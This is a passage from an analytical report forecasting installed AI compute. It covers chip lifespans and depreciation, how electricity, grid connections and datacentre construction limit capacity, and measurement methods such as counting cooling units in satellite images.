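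The argument that chips become obsolete is stronger than the argument that they wear out. Kshirsagar argues that Blackwell systems run inference four to five times as fast as an H100, so three-year-old chips can lose their value while still working. His follow-up article, *AI Chip Lifespans* (Princeton CITP), adds that there are too few second-hand buyers for the chips that large companies will discard. It also argues that rents in December 2025, about $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, had fallen almost to running costs.

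An owner deciding whether to switch off a chip should ignore its purchase price, because that money is already spent. The chip is worth running while it earns more than its running cost, unless something better could take its place. Zeoli puts an A100's running cost at about $0.40 an hour, including $0.05 for electricity, and its rent in September 2026 at $1.02 to $1.58. The rent would have to fall 60–75% before switching it off made sense. In August 2026 CoreWeave disclosed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The chip shortage of 2026 supports these rents, so old chips may earn much less once supply improves.

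Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by depreciating their chips over too many years (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*). Even if he is right that this would overstate their profits, the chips may still be running.

The companies have lengthened the accounting lives of their servers. Amazon raised its figure from three years to four in 2020 and later to six, Microsoft went from four to six in 2022, and Meta went in steps from four to five and a half. Meta's last extension cut its 2025 depreciation charge by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, so companies have a financial reason to prefer long lives.

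SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) lists depreciation periods of six years for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, and five and four years for two smaller AI cloud companies, Lambda and Nebius. It predicts that the hyperscalers will settle on five years. The hyperscalers chose the six-year period before the main wave of AI spending, based largely on experience with ordinary servers, so it is weak evidence about how long accelerators last.

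Ma also reports three replies to Burry from the research firm Alpine Macro:

- **Software:** Better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. This helps an old chip to cover its running cost, but new chips also benefit from better software, so it does less to protect old ones from replacement.
- **Inference:** Serving models often does not require the latest hardware. SiliconANGLE similarly describes two years of training, two of live inference and two of less urgent work. The A100's long use fits this pattern, although the boundaries between the stages are a rough framework and not measurements.
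- **China:** Chinese buyers want chips that American companies no longer need. A resale to China takes a chip out of one company's fleet but leaves it in the world's stock.

A forecaster can count a resold chip twice, once at each site. Epoch AI uses the retirement formula to put an upper limit on this error. If owners sell chips after three years and capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, second-hand chips make up less than 1/2.3³, or about a twelfth, of the total.

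Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the accounting isn't proved right just because an old chip still works, since the chip may have lost most of its value. He bases the decision to keep or replace a chip on its "value in use", meaning what it will earn inside the owner's business. Its resale value can be far lower, because other companies may have no use for specialised equipment. Burry could therefore be right about profits even if a forecaster is also right to keep five-year-old chips in the stock.

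For a baseline forecast, an average chip life of about six years, with few losses in the first four, fits this evidence better than one to three years. The main reason to expect earlier retirement is that an old chip may take up power or space that a new one could use better.

### How the binding limit affects retirement

When electricity limits how much compute a site can run, its owner can gain capacity by replacing working chips with more efficient ones. An H100 needs about 1.8 kilowatts of facility power, while new chips need about 1 kilowatt per H100e. A site with 18 megawatts can therefore run 10,000 H100s or 18,000 H100e of new chips. Replacing the H100s takes 18,000 H100e of new chips but adds only 8,000 H100e of capacity.

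If chips are scarce and another site has spare power, the owner is better off keeping the H100s and installing the new chips at the other site. The new chips would then add their full 18,000 H100e to the installed total, because no H100s would be retired.

The costs also indicate which chips should be retired first. Servers and networks account for about $24,000 of the $35,000 all-in cost per H100e used earlier, and an owner who replaces chips in an existing building has to pay only for that part. If A100 servers have the same overheads as H100 servers, A100s need about 3.2 kilowatts per H100e.

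| Chip replaced | New H100e that fit in the power of one old H100e | Net gain | Cost per H100e gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.8 | 0.8 | $54,000 |
| A100 | 3.2 | 2.2 | $35,000 |

Replacing A100s costs about as much per unit of compute gained as building a new site. Replacing H100s costs about 50% more, so it makes sense mainly when new power would arrive too late. These figures leave out the resale value of the old chips, which would favour replacement, and the income lost during the work, which would count against it. The case for replacing H100s would also be stronger on tasks where Blackwell's advantage is larger than its peak speed suggests.

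Princeton CITP expects H100s to become uneconomic in power-limited datacentres because newer chips earn more revenue per kilowatt. The calculation supports this for some sites, but Rajgopal notes that new chips may need different power and cooling equipment, or even a new building. An A100 in a hall that cannot cool Blackwell racks is not keeping a newer chip out. Scarce power also makes any chip that already has a power connection more valuable, at least until its replacement arrives.

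A shortage of money is also a reason to keep old chips. Goedecke argues that if AI funding dried up, companies would keep running chips that cover their costs instead of buying more efficient ones. By contrast, Oak Ridge retired its Titan supercomputer while it could still run, choosing to spend its money and maintenance effort on a newer one, Summit.

Shortages can delay retirement. In response to the memory shortage of 2026, Meta planned to keep some of its non-AI servers for seven years instead of the usual six, and to give AI systems priority when buying new hardware. This is indirect evidence about accelerators, but their owners have the same incentive to keep old hardware when replacements are hard to get.

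In the stock-and-flow model, retiring an H100 can therefore lower or raise the installed total, depending on what limits it. When chip supply is the limit, the total falls by one H100e. When electricity is the limit and new chips are available, retirement frees enough power for 1.8 H100e, so the total rises. In the earlier 40-gigawatt example, replacing all 19 million H100s would raise the total from 25 million to 40 million H100e, but only if makers could supply another 34 million H100e. Using the same survival curve in every scenario misses this effect, so forecasters should assume that the least efficient chips retire sooner when electricity is the limit.

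## How much electricity allows

Each new generation of chips needs less facility power per H100e, so the same electricity supply can run more compute. That supply depends on power plants, lines and equipment that usually take longer to build than datacentres.

### From a gigawatt to a number of chips

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but an eight-GPU server draws 1,275 watts per GPU, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Adding 14% for other computing equipment brings IT power to roughly 1,450 watts per GPU. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, an H100 needs 1.7 to 2.0 kilowatts of facility power, a range that includes the 1.8 kilowatts used earlier.

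Applying the same steps to Nvidia's GB200 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, gives 2.5 to 2.9 kilowatts per GPU. Each GPU counts as 2.53 H100e, so the rack needs only 1.0 to 1.2 kilowatts per H100e.

Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is harder to convert. Nvidia lists 17.5 × 10¹⁵ dense 8-bit operations per second for each of its 72 Rubin GPUs, or 8.84 H100e. It also says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of these GPUs using a feature called MaxLPS, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU for the whole site. That is no more than a GB200 needs, although AgentWiki, a weaker source, puts Rubin's rated power at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, compared with 1.2 for the GB200's GPUs. Nvidia's figure would then leave only 0.2 to 0.7 kilowatts per GPU for everything else at the site. Operators could perhaps manage this by running the chips below their rated power, but the chips might then run slower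 than listed.

| Per GPU | H100 | GB200 | Rubin, with GB200 overheads | Rubin, Nvidia's site figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated chip power (kW) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8–2.3 | not used |
| IT power (kW) | 1.45 | 2.1 | 3.1–4.0 | not used |
| Facility power (kW) | 1.7–2.0 | 2.5–2.9 | 3.8–5.6 | 2.5 |
| H100e | 1 | 2.53 | 8.84 | 8.84 |
| Facility power per H100e (kW) | 1.7–2.0 | 1.0–1.2 | 0.43–0.64 | 0.28 |
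| H100e per gigawatt | 0.5–0.6 million | 0.9–1.0 million | 1.6–2.3 million | 3.5 million |

The column with GB200 overheads is the safer basis for a forecast until operators publish measurements. Even on those figures, a gigawatt of Rubin chips provides about three to four times as many H100e as a gigawatt of H100s, so the choice of chip matters as much as the supply of power. A year's shipments of 39 million H100e would need 39 to 45 gigawatts if they were all GB200s and 17 to 25 gigawatts if they were all Rubin.

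The energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The installed fleet's efficiency improves with a delay because old chips stay in use.

### How much power AI uses

Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. That is an average of 1.5 kilowatts for each of the 20 million H100e sold. Epoch AI multiplied the chips' total rated power by 2.5 to allow for overheads. The estimate assumes that every chip is installed and running at full power, so actual consumption was lower.

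Datacentre power needs have roughly doubled every year, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Another doubling would bring the total to about 60 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

Datacentre records provide a rough check. The 99 sites Epoch AI tracks have 20.4 gigawatts of facility power capacity. In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's running AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. If the other sites use as much power per H100e, the world total is about 44 gigawatts (range 26 to 68). A total somewhat below 60 gigawatts makes sense because many chips sold in 2026 are not yet running. The untracked sites may also have older chips that need more power per H100e, which would raise the total.

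### Why gigawatts and terawatt-hours must stay separate

A gigawatt measures the rate at which a site can draw electricity, while a terawatt-hour measures the energy it uses over a period. One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year adds up to 8.76 terawatt-hours. The number of chips that can run at once depends on the gigawatts available, but most official energy projections are in terawatt-hours.

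The main projections come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA put the electricity used by all datacentres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projected 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand. It expects use at AI-focused datacentres to triple over those five years. Tech Jacks Solutions gives the IEA's 2030 figure for these sites as 465 terawatt-hours, so a tripling implies about 155 in 2025.

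Epoch AI's estimated 30 gigawatts of capacity would use 263 terawatt-hours if it ran all year, well above the IEA's figure of 155. Most of the gap arises because capacity was added during the year and some of it was idle. If capacity doubled during 2025, it averaged about 22 gigawatts. At the usual average draw of 60–80% of capacity, AI datacentres would have used 114 to 152 terawatt-hours, close to the IEA's figure.

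Converting a year's energy directly into a number of chips gives a large underestimate. Spread evenly over the year, 155 terawatt-hours is 18 gigawatts, enough for 12 million H100e at 1.5 kilowatts each, but 20 million had been sold by the end of the year.

The same confusion can make a power grid seem to have more spare capacity than it does. American coal plants and the more efficient gas plants ran at only 50–55% of capacity over the past decade, according to S&P Global, so they could have produced far more energy in a typical year. But supply has to match demand at every moment, and on the hottest summer afternoon there may be little capacity to spare.

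The IEA's central projection has barely changed since 2025, when its *Energy demand from AI* gave 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. The agency argues that shortages of energy equipment and chips make faster growth before 2030 less likely, though it says growth could be faster after that. It projects that consumption at AI-focused sites will triple in five years to 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, which means growth of about 25% a year, compared with 50% in 2025. At 70% average use, the 44 gigawatts estimated above would already consume about 270 terawatt-hours a year. Growth would have to slow sharply for consumption to reach only 465 in 2030, so the projection looks low unless the shortages get much worse.

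Forecasts in gigawatts are higher. Anthropic expected in 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Ostrovsky writes that American AI datacentres could reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. That forecast already assumes some slowdown from annual doubling, which would take American capacity past 100 gigawatts during 2028 if half of the 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 was in the United States.

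### What slows new supply

Building a datacentre usually takes less time than adding to the grid that supplies it. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* gives the times in the table for datacentres, transformers and transmission lines. The turbine figure is an IEA estimate reported in *The IEA Weighs in*, and the figure for the grid connection wait is from Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

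| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Datacentre design and construction | 18–24 months |
| Large transformer | 2–4 years |
| Grid connection for a power plant (US median) | about 4½ years |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years |
| High-voltage transmission line | 7–10 years or more |

Large datacentres and power plants wait for a grid connection while the grid operator studies how they would change the flow of electricity and which lines or substations would need upgrades. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months more recently. Works in Progress therefore argues that the country is short of grid connections rather than energy.

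Limited capacity on local transmission lines can stop new datacentres even where there is enough generation. Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, paused new datacentre connections in 2022 because its transmission lines could not carry the load. Mytton reports in *AI's power problem* that Dominion later resumed connections, with limits until a new high-voltage line was ready, which it expected in 2026.

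Manufacturers of gas turbines and transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are wary of building too many factories. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, but the IEA expects modest expansion at existing factories and few new ones.

Utilities also have reason to be cautious about demand forecasts. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest assumed that electricity demand would keep growing by 7% a year, as it had for two decades, and predicted serious shortages by the 1980s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) describes how these forecasts led the Washington Public Power Supply System to issue bonds for new power plants. Demand grew far more slowly, and in 1983 the agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of debt for two reactors it never finished.

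### Ways round the grid

**On-site gas.** A datacentre can generate its own electricity, known as behind-the-meter power because it does not pass through the utility's meter. The main options, according to SemiAnalysis, include turbines derived from jet engines, larger industrial turbines, piston engines and fuel cells. Some are available much sooner than the largest turbines. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, built its first Colossus datacentre, a 140-megawatt site, in 122 days with the help of temporary gas turbines. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby parts of Memphis afterwards.

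On-site power is becoming common among the largest companies. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft has signed deals for more than 5 gigawatts this year. Google, which had been the most reluctant, plans 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines at one campus and 900 megawatts of fuel cells in Wyoming.

These figures overstate the number of chips that the equipment can run, because a site without grid backup needs spare generators for breakdowns, maintenance and swings in demand. The IEA puts the excess at 30–70%:

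usable on-site power = generating capacity ÷ (1 + excess)

Microsoft's 5 gigawatts would then support 2.9 to 3.8 gigawatts of datacentres, or roughly 3 to 4 million H100e at GB200 efficiency. Generation makes up about 7% of a datacentre's cost, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. If a datacentre costs $30 billion per gigawatt, generation accounts for $2.1 billion of that, and building 50% more generation would add about $1 billion.

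Many announced projects may never be built. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but had only 5.6 gigawatts under construction at the time of the IEA's count. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States.

**Flexible demand.** Grids are sized for the few hours each year when demand is highest, so a datacentre that uses less power in those hours can connect without new power plants. Duke University researchers found that the American grid could supply nearly 100 gigawatts of extra demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.5% (Mother Jones, 2025). That cut equals about 44 hours of complete shutdown a year, and the average interruption would last less than three hours. Ostrovsky gives 76 gigawatts for a cut of 0.25%.

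The lost computing time would be small compared with waiting several years for a connection. Batteries could avoid even that loss by supplying power for a few hours at a time. The IEA expects datacentres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030, partly to smooth out AI servers' sudden changes in demand. But the Duke estimate is for the country as a whole, and flexible demand cannot help where a local line is full all day. Ostrovsky also notes that datacentres would already be making their demand flexible if it were easy.

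**Other regions.** Companies can also build where power is easier to get. IFP reports that Scala, an American-owned developer, proposed a 5-gigawatt campus in Brazil for AI work that the United States could not power, and that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Building abroad brings other risks, and the IEA notes that datacentres in conflict zones have been attacked. Fortune (2025) quoted the technology analyst Rui Ma as saying that people at AI hubs in China treated energy as "a given". China's spare power does not automatically raise the world's installed stock, because American export controls restrict the advanced chips China can buy.

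### Whether buyers can pay their way past the limit

Many analysts see electricity as the main long-run limit on AI. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. It focuses on "speed-to-power", or how soon a site can get electricity.

In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, December 2025), Ho, Edelman, You and Denain argue instead that electricity costs too little, compared with chips, to hold back buyers for long. Ostrovsky likewise argues that companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, whether from gas, solar or flexible use of the grid.

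At GB200 efficiency and 70% average use, one H100e uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours a year. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the low end of the average American price since 2000, that costs about $920. Spreading the $35,000 all-in capital cost over six years gives about $5,800 a year. Electricity is therefore about 14% of the combined cost of electricity and capital, and doubling its price would raise that total by 14%.

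Paying twice as much for gas turbines could be worthwhile if it let a datacentre start one month earlier. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that the three largest turbine makers expect to sell about 100 gigawatts of gas turbines over five years for $100 billion. Doubling the price would add $1 billion per gigawatt, or about 3% of the cost of a datacentre. A gigawatt of GB200 racks holds about 1 million H100e, which would bring in around $1.5 billion a month if fully rented at $2 an hour each. The extra $100 billion would also equal 20 years of the turbine makers' current capital spending, so they could afford to expand.

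Paying more, though, increases one buyer's share of the equipment faster than it increases the total supply. A company that pays double may get its turbines early, but until the factories expand, another buyer has to wait longer. AI companies can keep growing this way as long as they buy only part of the world's turbines and transformers, much as they first grew by outbidding phone makers for chip capacity. Higher offers also do little to speed up a grid study or win over residents who oppose a project.

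For the next two or three years, the price argument looks stronger, because buyers have shown that they will pay for alternatives to the grid. But by around 2030, the electricity system would be too small for AI's power capacity to keep doubling every year. Five more doublings from the end of 2025 would bring that capacity to 960 gigawatts by the end of 2030, which at 70% average use would take almost a fifth of the world's electricity.

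Computing capacity would keep growing even if growth in power slowed. If power grew by 25% a year and the fleet's energy efficiency by 40%, capacity would grow by 75% a year.

### Utility forecasts and the supply of chips

Forecasters can also run the conversion in reverse to test whether there will be enough chips to use the electricity that utilities plan to supply. The consulting firm London Economics International did this in *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group. The firm concluded that the utilities were planning for more datacentres than the world's chip makers could supply with chips.

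The firm added up forecasts covering 77% of the American power sector and found 57 gigawatts of datacentre growth from 2025 to 2030. It assumed that each AI chip would need about 1.5 kilowatts in 2025 and 1.75 kilowatts in 2030, including its share of the building's overheads. On those assumptions, the forecasts implied 5.8 million new chips a year. The firm estimated global supply by starting from the 3.85 million chips shipped in 2023 and assuming average growth of 10.7% a year, to 7.9 million in 2030. The chips made worldwide from 2025 to 2030 would use 63 gigawatts. The United States would need 90% of them to match the forecasts, although it accounts for less than half of demand.

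No utility appears to have published a reply, but chip sales have already exceeded the firm's supply estimate. The firm's growth rates imply about 5.1 million chips for 2025, needing 7.6 gigawatts. The five largest designers shipped about 2.45 million in the third quarter of 2025, a faster annual rate than the firm expected for 2030. If the power needed by all chips sold doubled to 30 gigawatts in 2025, that year's chips needed about 15 gigawatts. Another doubling in 2026 would add 30 gigawatts, so chips sold in those two years would need 45 of the supposed 63 gigawatts.

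The firm's main mistake was to use growth forecasts for the whole chip industry. AI chips have grown much faster than the industry, partly by taking factory capacity from other products. It also assumed that the amount of silicon per chip would stay the same, although Blackwell had already doubled the number of dies per chip. With half of the world's chips, the United States would have filled about 22 of the 57 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Filling the rest by 2030 would take about 17 gigawatts of chips a year worldwide, well below the 2026 rate.

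The firm's other, stronger reason for doubting the forecasts is that developers can cheaply request power for the same datacentre in several places and then build in only one. Many utilities have little reason to question these requests, because regulators let them earn a return on what they build. Grid Strategies, a consulting firm, found that utilities expected 90 gigawatts of new datacentre demand by 2030 while independent analysts expected about 65, according to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*. If the analysts are right, a forecaster who treated the utilities' figure as available power would include power for about 25 million H100e, at 1 kilowatt each, that nobody plans to install.

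## How much datacentre space allows

The datacentre limit is separate from the electricity limit because a site with a grid connection may still lack a finished building, a permit or switchgear (the switches and circuit breakers that divide incoming power among the halls).

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast in November 2025 that he didn't have enough "warm shells to plug into", meaning buildings with power and cooling in place but no computers yet. He said that chip supply was not the issue and that he could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*.

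Nadella said it was difficult to finish buildings quickly enough close to a power supply. He called this problem "power", and the headline is about electricity, but a forecaster could count his remark as evidence for either an electricity limit or a datacentre limit. He did not say how many chips were waiting.

### From land to running chips

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to work out when land clearing starts, when a site first operates, and when the whole site reaches 1 gigawatt of facility power. Images show when a roof is finished but not what is happening under it, so Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network take 150 days after the roof is finished. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, it waits for evidence of both.

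The first row of the table comes from *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026). The second row comes from Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026), and the range in the last row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Land purchase to delivery | Can exceed 4 years |
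| Building the shell | 18–24 months in most US markets |
| Finished roof to first operation | 150 days (assumed) |
| Start of construction to 1 gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years |

Large sites open in phases, so part of a site can be running while the rest is under construction. Epoch AI estimates that capacity at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, rose from 130,000 H100e in September 2025 to 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026. It is now about 1 million. A forecaster who counts a site's full planned capacity from its opening date will therefore overstate the datacentre limit, sometimes for years.

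Construction has become faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 American projects due in 2025. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, found that the median time from first structure to going online was five months shorter than in older planning models, and that large sites went up as quickly as smaller ones. It credits standard modular designs and closer control of suppliers. In the fastest project, Meta put chips in climate-controlled tents while the permanent buildings were unfinished, and the first structures appeared eight weeks after land clearing. SynMax left the tents out of its medians as a special case, and Meta's 11 projects were slower overall than the industry average.

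Even careful forecasts of opening dates have been too early. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass 1 gigawatt of facility power by July 2026. Epoch AI's latest figures can be converted to facility power with its usual allowance of 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and losses:

| Site | Expected to reach 1 gigawatt | Facility power in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.2–1.5 GW |
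| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.1–1.3 GW |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville | March 2026 (borderline) | 0.8–0.9 GW |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | Under 0.7 GW |
| OpenAI, Abilene | July 2026 | 1.0–1.2 GW |

Colossus 2 was late, since it had only half its present computing capacity in early April. Abilene had half of its capacity in late May, and Epoch AI by then expected the rest in November. Prometheus is harder to judge. Epoch AI put it at 760,000 H100e in May, but it is no longer among the five largest sites, the smallest of which has 637,000. Meta is unlikely to have removed chips, so Epoch AI has probably revised its estimate or drawn the site's boundaries differently. Some of the other gaps could also reflect better measurement rather than slow building.

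### What can be measured from above

Cooling equipment is the most useful thing in a satellite image, because nearly all the electricity that enters a datacentre leaves it as heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, estimates the capacity of each from its size and fans, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power equipment. Epoch AI's model estimated that seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provide 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's predictions with other evidence, they were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft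 building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Most of the sites are in the United States. Datacentres under 100 megawatts are easier to miss, and together they could hold a significant share of the remaining capacity.

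Since mid-2024, the largest site's power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, and its computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt rose by about 43% a year, close to the 40% improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware.

The record for compute at a single site may soon grow more slowly. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to overtake Colossus 2 until October 2027, when Google's Goodnight site should reach 2 million H100e. Meta's Hyperion would then take the record in January 2028 with 3.7 million. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 5 million by that date. Sites this large usually take more than a year to build, so most of those that could hold the record in early 2028 should already be visible.

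### Dense racks and old halls

Each rack position in a datacentre has a limit on power and cooling, so a site with enough total megawatts may still be unable to hold some chips. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, and a rack of four draws about 41 kilowatts. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws about 132 kilowatts, at 1.2 kilowatts per GPU multiplied by 1.53 for overheads. With the same overheads, a Rubin rack would draw 200 to 250 kilowatts.

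Air struggles to remove that much heat from one cabinet. The flow needed is

airflow in cubic metres per second = heat in kilowatts ÷ (1.2 × temperature rise in °C)

where 1.2 is the heat in kilojoules that warms a cubic metre of air by one degree. If the air warms by 15 degrees on its way through, the H100 rack needs 2.3 cubic metres a second and the Blackwell rack needs 7.3. Water can absorb about 3,500 times as much heat per litre as air, so two litres a second would do the same job for the Blackwell rack. Liquid-cooled servers pump coolant through metal plates attached to the chips. The building then needs pipes to every rack, pumps, heat exchangers, and chillers or cooling towers outside to get rid of the heat.

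A hall with 10 megawatts of IT power and positions for 250 air-cooled racks of 40 kilowatts each could run about 6,900 H100s. The same power would support Blackwell chips equivalent to about 12,000 H100s, but a 72-GPU Blackwell rack exceeds the 40-kilowatt limit for a single position. The owner cannot simply spread the 72 GPUs across several positions, because short copper cables inside the rack connect them. To use the new racks, the owner has to install liquid cooling and heavier power cables, and perhaps strengthen the floor. The hall earns no revenue during this work.

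Older halls can still house some AI chips. Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in air-cooled eight-GPU servers, and Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside, can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less viable as racks get denser. A forecaster should therefore compare liquid-cooled chips only with the space that can take them, because counting all empty space would overstate how many chips can be installed when most new ones arrive in dense racks.

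### How much announced space arrives late

The most widely quoted estimate of delays comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a company that tracks energy projects. It found that at least 16 gigawatts of datacentre capacity were due worldwide in 2026, of which about 5 were under construction and 11 had only been announced. Because construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, it predicted that 30–50% of the total would not be finished that year. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was late. News outlets turned this worldwide forecast into the claim that half of American datacentres due in 2026 would be delayed or cancelled.

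Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute both the counts of capacity under construction and the claim that projects are late. They write that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States, and that most of the supposedly late projects never had a realistic 2026 date. For example, only 50 megawatts of Cloudburst, a planned 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas, were scheduled to open in 2026, but some trackers listed the whole site as due that year. SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast of hyperscalers' North American construction for the end of 2026 by only about 1% in six months.

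Other evidence supports SemiAnalysis's criticism of the counts, although SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset and a stable forecast is not necessarily accurate. Sightline found that nearly 6 gigawatts came online in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). SynMax puts additions in the United States alone at about 11 gigawatts, and the AI chips sold worldwide that year needed about 15 gigawatts. Atlanta alone had 2.9 gigawatts under construction in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, which covers a report by the property firm CBRE. Sightline's dataset must therefore leave out a large part of the market, probably including many of the projects most likely to finish on time.

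Announcements are, by any count, a poor guide to how much datacentre space will open. Nearly 600 projects totalling more than 30 gigawatts were once due to open in 2026, but by April SynMax expected only about 200, totalling 10 gigawatts, to open that year. That would add slightly less American space than in 2025, while sales of AI computing capacity may grow 2.5-fold. Sightline, however, expected 2026 to set a record. If SynMax is right, a shortage of finished datacentres would leave many more chips waiting to be installed than in 2025.

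A datacentre building can be nearly finished and still unable to run chips. The cloud company Nebius planned to have 100 megawatts running in New Jersey by the end of 2025. The building's shell went up quickly, but the electrical and cooling work took much longer. By mid-December only about 25 megawatts were running, and workers were still installing the chillers for the next 25.

Core Scientific, which builds datacentres for CoreWeave, had promised 250 megawatts by the end of 2025. It blamed delays on permits, weather and a redesign for Nvidia's GB200. Images from late October showed several buildings without chillers at its site in Denton, Texas. Epoch AI's data put Denton at 40,000 H100 equivalents at the end of the year and 130,000 two months later, which means much of the capacity was only delayed.

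Delays affect a forecast more the longer they last. If builders plan 10 gigawatts for a year and 26% arrives a few months late, the year-end datacentre limit is 2.6 million H100e lower, assuming each H100e needs 1 kilowatt. All of that can be recovered the following year. Other delays could last much longer. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would hand over a large site in New Mexico in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects 2029 because the on-site power depends on a gas pipeline without a permitted route.

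Delayed "third party capacity deliveries" also led Microsoft to cut its 2026 capex forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion in October 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said some contracts for GPU capacity had slipped into the first half of 2027 (金融界, *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元*, 2026). Microsoft counts some long leases as capex, which is probably why the delays lowered the forecast.

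Microsoft's quarterly capex was $45.2 billion, against a forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). The shortfall of about $5 billion would pay for only about 140,000 H100e at $35,000 each. It is unclear from the reports whether the suppliers were waiting for buildings, power or chips.

### Switchgear and local opposition

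Even a well-run project can wait for electrical equipment. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a blog post by a company that installs datacentre equipment, reports waits of 45–80 weeks for switchgear. Builders who order early can receive it while the building's shell is going up, so the wait mainly delays those who order late or change the design.

Residents object to datacentres for reasons such as noise, water use and electricity bills. CBRE now ranks the need to win local support "on par with power procurement" as a constraint on development. Introl counts 54 temporary local bans on new construction, which have blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. Those projects would total about 2 gigawatts if the sum includes chips, or about 5 gigawatts if it covers only land and construction.

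Local opposition probably has a smaller immediate effect than these figures suggest. At least 12 American states had moratorium bills by April 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the measures mostly affected places with few serious projects. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, but the state had less than 5 megawatts planned. Most projects that lose a zoning vote today would have opened in 2028 or later, so opposition matters more for forecasts of those years than for the current stock.

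### From sale to operation

A chip that has been sold but is not yet in use may be waiting for datacentre space, or it may still be going through assembly, delivery or installation. Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers to a server maker, which then has to assemble, test and ship the rack. CoreWeave needed roughly three more months for installation in early 2025, so the full delay at that time could have been two quarters even with space ready.

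If chip sales grow by a factor of g each year, the retirement formula, g^(−L), gives the share of all chips that were sold at least L years ago. If chips start running L years after they are sold, this is also the share now running.

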